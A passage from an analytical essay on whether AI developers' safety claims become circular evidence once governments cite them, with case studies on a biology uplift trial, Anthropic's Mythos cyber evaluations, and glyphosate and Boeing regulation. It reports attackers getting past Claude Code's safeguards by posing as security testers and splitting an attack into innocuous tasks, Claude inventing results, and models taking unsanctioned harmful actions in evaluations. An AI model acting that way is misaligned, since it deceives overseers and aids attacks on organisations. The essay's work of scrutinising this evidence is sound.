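3. Readers take the official use of a threat model as confirmation that the danger is real.
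4. Dangers outside the developers' list get less study than they deserve.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant technology companies, which have their own interests at stake. It also warns that rushing to protect the public from a perceived threat can lead to regulatory capture. An official can adopt a company's assumption in good faith when no other expert is available to question it.

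Developers only partly chose the threat models, since all the broad categories are older than the companies' safety frameworks. Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control in 1951. In 2018 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI (then a small nonprofit) and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered automated hacking and political manipulation. Governments had feared biological weapons decades earlier, and banned them by treaty in the 1970s.

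Company and academic work on language models and biology appeared at almost the same time. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card came out about three months before a June 2023 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on whether chatbots could spread access to dangerous biotechnology. But some of the knowledge behind the system card came from outside OpenAI, which had consulted dozens of specialists, including experts on biological risk.

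Developers have more influence over the details inside each category. A tester assessing biological weapons risk, for example, still has to decide who the attacker is and how much help would be too much. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic set an important threshold at the point where a model gives substantial help to people with only basic technical training. SB 53 and the EU Code leave such details to the companies, even where officials chose the categories. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set these thresholds, and the EU Code asks its signatories to define risk levels themselves.

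Officials have departed from the developers' threat models in some places. The EU kept manipulation as a risk after OpenAI dropped it. UK AISI's agenda includes criminal misuse, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and the resilience of society, and none of the three company frameworks sets a threshold for either. But officials do appear to have accepted the general idea that a capability threshold is the right way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The companies' frameworks did much to establish that idea, although academics and nonprofit researchers also helped develop it.

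Official use of company evidence is sometimes read as confirmation of it. In the introduction to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) write that leading companies and governments have both highlighted biological risk from AI, citing the International AI Safety Report, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the White House together. These five sources are not all independent, because the Safety Report's best-known finding on this subject rests on documents from the same three companies. The apparent consensus is a sensible reason to run an experiment, as Hong and colleagues did, but a legislator would be mistaken to assume that experiments had produced it.

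Nobody has shown that developers are the reason dangers outside the list get less study. One of Wei's interviewees, an AI ethics researcher, complained that military, police and surveillance uses are ignored because attention goes to text and image generation. Hatheway makes a similar point about the US centre, which concentrates on national security and pays less attention to privacy or the reliability of information. But governments have long spent heavily on national security, so the centre might have made the same choice without any advice from industry. Bommasani and colleagues also left jobs and the environmental effects of data centres out of their report, which they explain by the limits of the governor's request.

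To test this last claim, a researcher would need to compare spending or the number of studies on different dangers before and after companies took up those dangers. If work on surveillance fell at institutes that former company staff joined and held steady elsewhere, that would be evidence for the claim.

Defenders of the official lists can also reply that a threat model can spread because it is right, just as doctors agree that smoking causes lung cancer because the evidence supports it. UK AISI's agents attacked real targets in July 2026, which gave officials direct evidence about one of the dangers on the developers' lists and made the origin of that category much less important.

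But that reply works only for dangers that somebody has tested in a way that could have produced a different result. When every tester relies on the same assumption, more agreement may only make it more likely that the shared method is broken, as in the earlier calculation about several agreeing tests. The laundering charge is therefore weak for hacking, where an institute can check whether a model broke in. It is stronger for biology, where most of the evidence came from written questions and planning exercises that were assumed to predict what people could do in a laboratory.

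### A trial that tested the assumption

Hong and colleagues tested that assumption in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They had to work out how to do five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The only training they received was in laboratory safety and, for four hours before the random assignment, in how to use AI models.

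The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within the range expected by chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the AI group, or about 21 people, and 12% for the internet group.

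These forecasts show how far the shared assumption had spread. The models did very well on written biology tests, and informed people expected the novices to benefit accordingly. But the models often gave the novices wrong DNA sequences and named the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, participants with AI models came to think the models were less useful, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

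AI may still have helped participants in the trial. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

So few people finished the core tasks that the planned comparison had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, by the researchers' own calculation. They therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a later, unplanned analysis. From this they estimated that AI models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect and even a slight hindrance but makes a very large benefit unlikely.

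This result is somewhat reassuring about the models, but only for the conditions of the trial. The real task would be harder because it would also involve buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do. On the other hand, half of them had a background in biological subjects but little laboratory experience, and someone more skilled at using AI might have got more out of it. The models, which included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, date from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do, and it is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

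Industry was also involved in the trial. Its funders were the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI companies; Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which was consulted on the design and authorised publication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind supplied the models, which had their safety classifiers switched off. Staff from those three companies and from Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run the study. Hong and colleagues name the suppliers but don't describe the terms of supply.

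Several features of the design nevertheless made it hard for a funder to steer the result. The funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or carried out the study. The researchers registered their main measure before the study began. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from. A large benefit could have embarrassed the companies by making their products look dangerous, and a small one by making their warnings look exaggerated.

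By the grades used earlier, the trial was an independent check of whether good written answers translate into laboratory success for novices, except that it relied on developers for the models. Its results contradicted the experts' forecasts. It was only a partial check of the wider threat model, because it kept the assumption that the threat is a novice working alone. A trial of novices cannot show whether a trained biologist would gain much more or much less from the same models.

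## What do developers prove when they cite a government assessment?

To show that a company's claim has become circular evidence, a reader needs the company's original statement, the official document that used it, and a later company statement citing that document. The three chains traced here all begin with a statement by Anthropic. Only one chain is fully public, and in that case the government had run its own test.

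### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, a model the company gave only to selected organisations so they could repair their software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting such flaws, but it cited no government test for either claim.

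The evidence came from the company's own tests. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that they gave the model a program's source code on an isolated system and asked it to find a security flaw. Another run of the model then screened the resulting reports, and contractors checked the most serious ones by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the 198 reports they reviewed.

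The team also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

Outsiders could check few of these claims in April because over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the problem and published hashes of documents about some of the flaws. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check it against the published hash and confirm that Anthropic had the same text in April, but the hash can't show that the flaw was serious.

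### What UK AISI's test added

The British institute, AISI, published its own results later that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

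The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. It succeeded 73% of the time on short expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones proves little by itself, because two equally good versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence of improvement.

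Anyone who cites these results needs to know which model version was tested. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the organisations in Project Glasswing received the stronger version, so UK AISI's April result probably describes a weaker model than the one those organisations were using.

The tests bear on only some of Anthropic's claims:

| Anthropic's claim | What UK AISI did | Grade |
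|---|---|---|
| The model is much better at hacking than earlier models | Ran several models on its own tasks and found Mythos Preview ahead of the earlier ones | Independent check |
| The model can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself | Watched it do so on a simulated network | Independent check |
| The model is far better than Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into exploits | Set puzzles that require exploits, but did not repeat the Firefox experiment | Partial check |
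| The model found thousands of serious unknown flaws, some in every major operating system and browser | Nothing | Not checked |
| Engineers without security training can get a working exploit from it overnight | Nothing | Not checked |

Even the independent checks relied on Anthropic to supply the model. A test range cannot support the claim about unknown flaws, because its builders already know its weaknesses. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD's maintainers have repaired the flaw, so any competent programmer can now study it without a government's help.

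### One test that may look like two

The system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview already described a very similar test. Outside partners, whom the section on cyber testing does not name, tried an early version of the model on private cyber ranges. The model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but it failed on a range that simulated industrial equipment. The results also suggested that it could attack small networks with weak security. UK AISI reported the same findings from its own tests. The card says an expert would need over 10 hours to complete the corporate network attack, which is consistent with the institute's estimate of 20 hours.

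The two documents probably describe the same test. If so, a reader who treats the external test in the system card and the government test reported later in April as separate is counting one test twice, although neither document contains a false statement.

Later summaries can further obscure who tested what. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS, cites Anthropic's assessments and independent evaluations together as evidence of the model's advances in finding flaws, writing exploits and automating attacks. UK AISI had not tested the claim that had attracted the most attention, that the model could find unknown flaws in real software, but a reader of the paper could easily conclude that both kinds of evidence covered all three skills.

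### How the result came back to Anthropic

Anthropic cited the government's result on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. It wrote that its partners' experience of the model "tallies with external testers’ experience". The first supporting evidence it listed was UK AISI's report that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve both of the institute's cyber ranges.

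The statement about UK AISI is accurate, but it only weakly supports the number of flaws. A model that can take over a simulated network may well be good at finding flaws in real software, because the skills overlap. But the institute did not count flaws in anyone's software, and its result would have been the same if the partners had found one thousand flaws instead of ten thousand.

Anthropic also left out the success rates and the institute's main reservations: the networks had no active defenders, and the model started with access to the networks. The company knew about these limits, because it had reported similar ones in its April system card. Someone who read only the update would probably have overestimated what UK AISI had shown.

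The other evidence in the list varies in how independent it is. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws while testing the model, a result that bears directly on the claim. XBOW, which sells automated security testing, praised the model's performance on its own test of web exploits. Anthropic also lists ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which it calls academic benchmarks, but mentions only near the end of the update that it supported the development of both.

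Better evidence about the flaws appears further down. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 possible flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The second figure looks worse than the 89% agreement on severity that Carlini and colleagues reported in April from a much smaller sample. The samples may differ, but the larger review suggests that the model overrates severity fairly often.

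The model rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, but reviewers rejected its rating in more than a third of the cases they checked. Anthropic published this less flattering figure and adjusted its estimate, expecting nearly 3,900 of the flaws to be confirmed at that severity. The review is only a partial check because Anthropic arranged it and supplied the reports. Still, the reviewers disagreed with the model often enough that their agreement in the other cases is informative.

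UK AISI's results also led to official advice. In April AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic's May update then recommended security measures from the same centre and from NIST. Citing such advice doesn't make the evidence circular, because installing updates is sensible however good the model is at hacking.

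The chain is much harder to follow in the United States, where officials were discussing the model's abilities with Anthropic before UK AISI published its results.

### The AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) gave outsiders less to examine. It describes how a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

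According to the company, the attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then explored networks, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The most striking claim was that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic based this on the speed and volume of requests and on patterns of activity, but did not define a unit of work, and the share depends heavily on that definition. In the two examples for which the company gives times, Claude worked for between one and six hours and the human operators for between 2 and 20 minutes, so AI's share of the time was at least 86%. But AI's share of the important decisions was small, because people made nearly all of them, including whom to attack,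 when to break in and which data to take.

Anthropic's evidence came from records of how the group used Claude, which the company acknowledged was all it could see. It also disclosed that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Logs of what Claude reported are therefore poor evidence that an intrusion succeeded unless someone confirms it with the victim.

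Security researchers objected mainly to what Anthropic had left out of its report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) relays accusations that the report was "made up" or overstated the incident. The security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised it for including no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file codes that defenders can look for in their own records. He also thought existing security tools would probably detect the open-source software the attackers had used.

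A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also complained that defenders had received no indicators and no clue to who was responsible. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that other researchers doubted the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed.

The closest thing to a reply came from Anthropic's Jacob Klein, who said he could not share all the evidence for the attribution to China, according to CyberScoop. An investigator may have good reasons for secrecy, but his statement did not answer the questions about autonomy or the missing indicators.

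I think the objections give good reason to doubt the percentage, but less reason to doubt that the campaign happened. Anthropic said it had notified the authorities and affected organisations, who could have contradicted an invented story. It also admitted that spies had misused its product for some time before it noticed. CyberScoop reports that researchers at New York University had built a similar system with a public version of ChatGPT and automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work shows that such an attack was feasible, but it isn't evidence about GTG-1002.

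Two influential documents draw on Anthropic's account of the campaign. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The ATT&CK entry on the campaign repeats the main facts from Anthropic's report but describes the attackers more cautiously, as having a "likely China nexus". Its title, "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign", does name Anthropic, so readers can see whose account it is. Bengio and colleagues, who had no access to Anthropic's logs, also cited the company's report in the International AI Safety Report.

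Both only repeat existing claims about the facts of the campaign. A victim could check those claims independently against its own network records, and some of the targets were government agencies. When the story broke, SC Media noted that victims or governments might confirm it later, since such investigations take time.

Anthropic's account of the campaign spread into official and semi-official documents, but Anthropic does not appear to have then cited those documents as confirmation. Neither of its 2026 Project Glasswing posts cites MITRE or the International AI Safety Report for that purpose.

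### Exercises with the American and British institutes

An earlier case is harder to judge because the government's part was private. In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House science office its proposals for American AI policy, in which it said that exercises with the US and UK institutes supported its findings on the biological risks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An exercise would be an independent check if the institutes designed and scored it themselves, but a partial check at most if officials watched the company's own test. In November 2024, the institutes published a joint test of an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that included biology, but results for that model can't confirm a finding about its successor.

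The White House could ask the American institute, which belonged to the same government, what it had found. Members of the public who read the submission could not, so they had to rely on Anthropic's own description of the institutes' conclusions to judge whether the government supported its claims.

### What system cards cite

System cards usually name the outside tester and the subject of the test, so they are easier to check than policy papers. The table gives examples from 2026.

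| System card | Outside tester | What the citation supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April | The US centre on biology and hacking; UK AISI and Irregular on hacking | Test results |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, April | METR and Epoch AI on AI research | The company's risk assessment |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | METR on AI research | A finding that the model remains well below human engineers |
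| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, July | UK AISI on cyber ranges | Test results |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September | METR | Part of the company's risk assessment |

Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched on 22 September, also reports that external testing agreed with the company's finding on AI research. METR, a nonprofit, did the testing behind similar statements in the cards of June and 1 September, and probably did it here too. The phrase "external testing" therefore does not show that a government agreed.

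A test result that agrees with a developer's conclusion can also be very weak evidence for it. In the June card, Anthropic wrote that METR's testing "was consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion that the model was well below the company's human engineers at AI research. Almost any result is consistent with that conclusion if the test is too easy or too short to reveal a stronger model.

According to the Mythos Preview card, outside partners gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights. Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The partners estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week for the work. Anthropic described the result as a lower bound on the model's ability because the model had too little time to run many experiments.

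A lower bound can show that a model has reached some level of skill, but it cannot rule out a higher one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, which is the ability to compress two years of progress into one. The partners' test could not establish this. Anthropic said that the most important factor in its conclusion was its staff's daily experience with the model, and that it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

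Anthropic also wanted to show that the model's unusually large improvement had come from human researchers, not from AI doing their work. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, but the details were commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information than it gave the public. Such reviewers can catch mistakes that other outsiders can't, but readers benefit only if they learn what the reviewers concluded.

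A government test cited in a system card doesn't mean that a government approved the release. Anthropic treats outside assessments as one source of evidence, and its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgment about risk. UK AISI could not properly test whether GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. UK AISI's testing was at best a partial check on the safety of the version OpenAI released.

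Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the company had let the institute test the earlier Mythos 5, although that model was also restricted to selected American organisations. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That may be a large improvement, but it is the company's own finding, and Anthropic cautioned that the simulations do not predict real-world behaviour.

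System cards also use official definitions. For legal purposes, Anthropic defines a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures close to those in California's SB 53. A company that adopts a legislature's threshold is complying with the law, which is not evidence of how likely such a disaster is.

Developers sometimes cite outside findings to justify a less favourable assessment, rather than using a government's authority to promote their products. In its September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. The disclosures made that summer included UK AISI's report on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions.

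These examples come from only two developers. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft may cite governments differently.

### The case for citing official tests

Developers can reasonably reply that a government test is often the strongest outside evidence available. Before a model's release, few other organisations have both the access and the skill to test it. Without UK AISI, Anthropic's list of support for Mythos Preview would have consisted of a software maker using the model, a security company with a product to sell, and two benchmarks Anthropic had helped develop. The institute had designed its own ranges, and it showed that it would publish unimpressive results when it reported the model's early failure on Cooling Tower.

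Leaving out official tests would also mislead readers, who might think that no government had examined the model or that the company was hiding a bad result. In its April card, Anthropic reported both the model's success and the external testers' reservations, and readers would have missed both if the company had omitted the test. Developers may also be more willing to give institutes access if they can cite the results later.

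This is a good argument for citing government tests, but it doesn't justify citing them for claims they did not test. In May, Anthropic could have written that UK AISI had seen the model take over a small, undefended simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts. That sentence would have been about as long as the one it published, and a company with a well-defended network could have seen from it that the test had not covered its situation.

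## What happened when other regulators relied on company evidence?

Companies in other industries also cite official assessments in their own defence. In November 2025 a scientific journal retracted a paper on the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate. Bayer, which sells glyphosate, replied that regulators worldwide had "conducted their own independent assessments" and agreed that it does not cause cancer, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Outsiders can check that reply more closely than most claims about AI, because lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries have exposed how companies influenced some of the evidence. Investigators obtained similar information about Boeing's 737 MAX airliner after two of the aircraft crashed.

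### How company text entered the German report

A company that wants the European Union to approve a pesticide must pay for a prescribed set of safety tests. It submits the results and its own summaries of them in a dossier. One member state, called the rapporteur, drafts an assessment. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the other member states then review the draft, and the public can comment. Germany was the rapporteur when glyphosate's approval came up for renewal in the 2010s, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the risks to health. BfR's *Glyphosate assessment* (2017) explains that the law does not provide for authorities to run their own experiments.

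In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while Germany's BfR said it was not. People began to ask who had really written the German report, and nine members of the European Parliament, from the socialist, green and left-wing groups, eventually commissioned a study to find out.

In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used software to compare the German report with the application from the Glyphosate Task Force, a group of pesticide companies led by Monsanto. They measured the copied text as a share of all characters, then read the matching passages and classified as plagiarism those that the authority had presented as its own work.

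| Part of the German report | Authority responsible | Copied from the application | Judged to be plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health: the companies' own studies | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Health: published studies | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Environment: published studies | German Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The highest figure in the table is the least troubling because BfR had announced that it would reproduce the companies' summaries of their own studies, and it added its comments in italics so readers could tell who had written what.

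Readers had no such help in the chapters on published research, which came mostly from scientists outside the companies. All 58 of BfR's reliability ratings for these studies matched the companies' ratings word for word. BfR also copied much of a passage describing how Monsanto had reviewed the literature, under a heading that presented it as BfR's own approach.

The copying misled at least one expert. Eberhard Greiser, a former head of a large German epidemiology institute, accused BfR of scientific falsification because he thought its criticisms of several cancer studies were unfounded. The passages he quoted had come from the companies' dossier.

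BfR replied that authorities everywhere adopt passages from a dossier after checking them. It said it had reviewed all the original studies, deleted false statements and replaced interpretations it did not accept, and that it saw no reason to rewrite correct statements. EFSA likewise told a German broadcaster that its task was to review the manufacturer's self-assessment, "not to rewrite everything".

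This is a reasonable defence of copying in general. A correct sentence remains correct when an official copies it, and an official who compared it with the original study has at least partly checked it. BfR was also right that the practice was common, since the broadcaster found unattributed copying in 15 of 25 assessments of other pesticides. But readers can't tell which sentences BfR checked and which it only pasted. The members of parliament objected in an open letter (Noichl et al., 2019) that BfR's point about comments in italics applied only to the chapters on company studies. The German Environment Agency worked under the same procedure and copied almost nothing, so BfR could have written its own text.

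Helmut Burtscher-Schaden works for an environmental group and had made the accusation in a book two years earlier, so he had a stake in the result. But anyone can repeat the character count, because he and Stefan Weber published their data. Their further claim that copying influenced BfR's conclusion on cancer involves more judgement.

Their best evidence for it comes from experiments on mice. The companies had reported no statistically significant increase in tumours in four of five studies, but they had not used the statistical test that international guidelines recommended. BfR accepted this until IARC disagreed. It then re-examined the original studies in an addendum and recognised several significant increases, which it attributed to chance. BfR says the addendum, not the disputed report, became the main basis for its conclusion on cancer. It could correct the statistics because it had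 the companies' data, but it did so only after IARC challenged the result.

### The review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, scientists from outside Monsanto, published a paper in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluding that Monsanto's glyphosate weedkiller, Roundup, "does not pose a health risk to humans". The paper influenced official documents for years before it was retracted in 2025.

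A lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public in 2017. In one, an employee proposed that Monsanto save money by writing a new paper itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 paper that way. In another email, quoted by Terra Daily, a Monsanto scientist asked whether the team that had worked on that paper could be rewarded with Roundup polo shirts.

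New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he broke its rules on ghostwriting. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, denies that Monsanto's role amounted to authorship and points out that the paper thanked Monsanto scientists for their support. But few readers would have guessed from that acknowledgment that Monsanto employees had helped write the text.

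Alexander Kaurov and the historian Naomi Oreskes traced the paper's influence in a 2025 study, which they summarise in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025). They found that the paper was among the most cited 0.1% of academic works on glyphosate, and that the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its origins. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service used it to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and said that such reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" were among the most credible sources. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service continued to cite it without a warning after 2017.

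In these examples, officials treated a company's account as outside expertise. It is unclear how much any agency's conclusion depended on that account, since an agency may cite a well-known review and still do its own analysis.

The journal retracted the paper eight years after the emails became public. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him directly until Kaurov and Oreskes asked for a retraction in July 2025. His main reason for the retraction was that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the paper without being named. He also criticised the paper for relying on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed.

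### What the retraction says about glyphosate

Sixty-six scientists, several of whom work or have worked for chemical companies or consultancies, want the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so the company could not have supplied them. Regulators later examined those studies and reached similar conclusions. EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting would not have changed its assessment.

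The emails show only that readers who counted the paper as independent support for Monsanto were counting the company's own position twice. A hidden author does not make glyphosate dangerous, and removing the paper leaves the other evidence for and against the weedkiller's safety as strong as it was before.

Some of the support Borgert and colleagues cite has a similar weakness, though. They present a 2016 paper by expert panels as independent confirmation, but its lead author was Williams again. In 2018 three of his papers on glyphosate received long corrections because their authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. Borgert and colleagues also cite a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. The email about signing names him as a possible addition to the planned paper, though that doesn't show he agreed to anything. In June 2026, Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more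 papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reported a further inquiry into two papers, whose authors deny that anyone ghostwrote them.

The regulators' own assessments are much better evidence. BfR lists eight other authorities that had access to the original data and decided that glyphosate should not be classified as carcinogenic. They worked from largely the same studies. Any of them could have found a mistake in the analysis, but none could have discovered from a company's report that a laboratory had run an experiment badly and concealed it. The studies came from several competing companies, which makes one company's errors less serious, although all of the companies wanted approval. IARC relied on publicly available research and reached a different conclusion, and the history of the documents can't settle which conclusion is right.

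At the next renewal, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Hungary acted jointly as rapporteur for the European Union, which no longer depended on one national authority (Álvarez, Arena and colleagues, 2023, *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance glyphosate*). According to Borgert and colleagues, the conclusion was again similar.

### What Boeing assumed about its pilots

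A faulty assumption in the approval of an airliner came to light much faster. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and another crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, killing 157.

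American law lets the FAA delegate much of its certification work to a manufacturer's employees. They check designs and test results on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. Boeing had about 1,500 people in this role, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50. The FAA delegates this work because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a modern airliner, and because the people who know a part best usually work for the company that designed it.

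The crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which in some conditions tended to push the nose up. MCAS pushed it down again by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

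Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. On that assumption, the failure was not catastrophic, and Boeing could justify relying on a single sensor. The four-second figure came from federal guidance, so the regulator shared responsibility for it. But one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing did not give the FAA this result.

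The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found another gap in 2019. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when the nose moved unexpectedly, but without the alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. Pilots in a real emergency had to work out what was wrong while also dealing with several warnings.

Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. Simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737 would have added to airlines' costs, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement.

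### What the FAA did not examine

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far in one activation. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training still had the earlier, weaker version in mind when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials. A jury later acquitted the only pilot who stood trial.

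Concealment was only part of the problem. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reviewed the certification in 2019 and found that nobody at the FAA had assessed MCAS as a complete system. Boeing's documents described it in pieces, and the FAA had left much of the safety analysis to Boeing. The House committee also reported cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical specialists. Staff for the Democratic majority wrote the committee's report, but other inquiries agreed with its main criticisms of how the FAA had handled MCAS.

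After the first crash, the FAA did make one important estimate of its own, that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that calculation. Despite its independent estimate, the FAA had trusted pilots who were told about the problem to manage it, which was close to Boeing's original assumption.

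Congress changed the rules in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA may no longer delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will respond. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. Companies may not put pressure on employees who do the FAA's work. The act also authorised money for more specialists. It still allowed delegation, so Congress evidently thought the FAA could rely on company engineers if it examined the right things itself.

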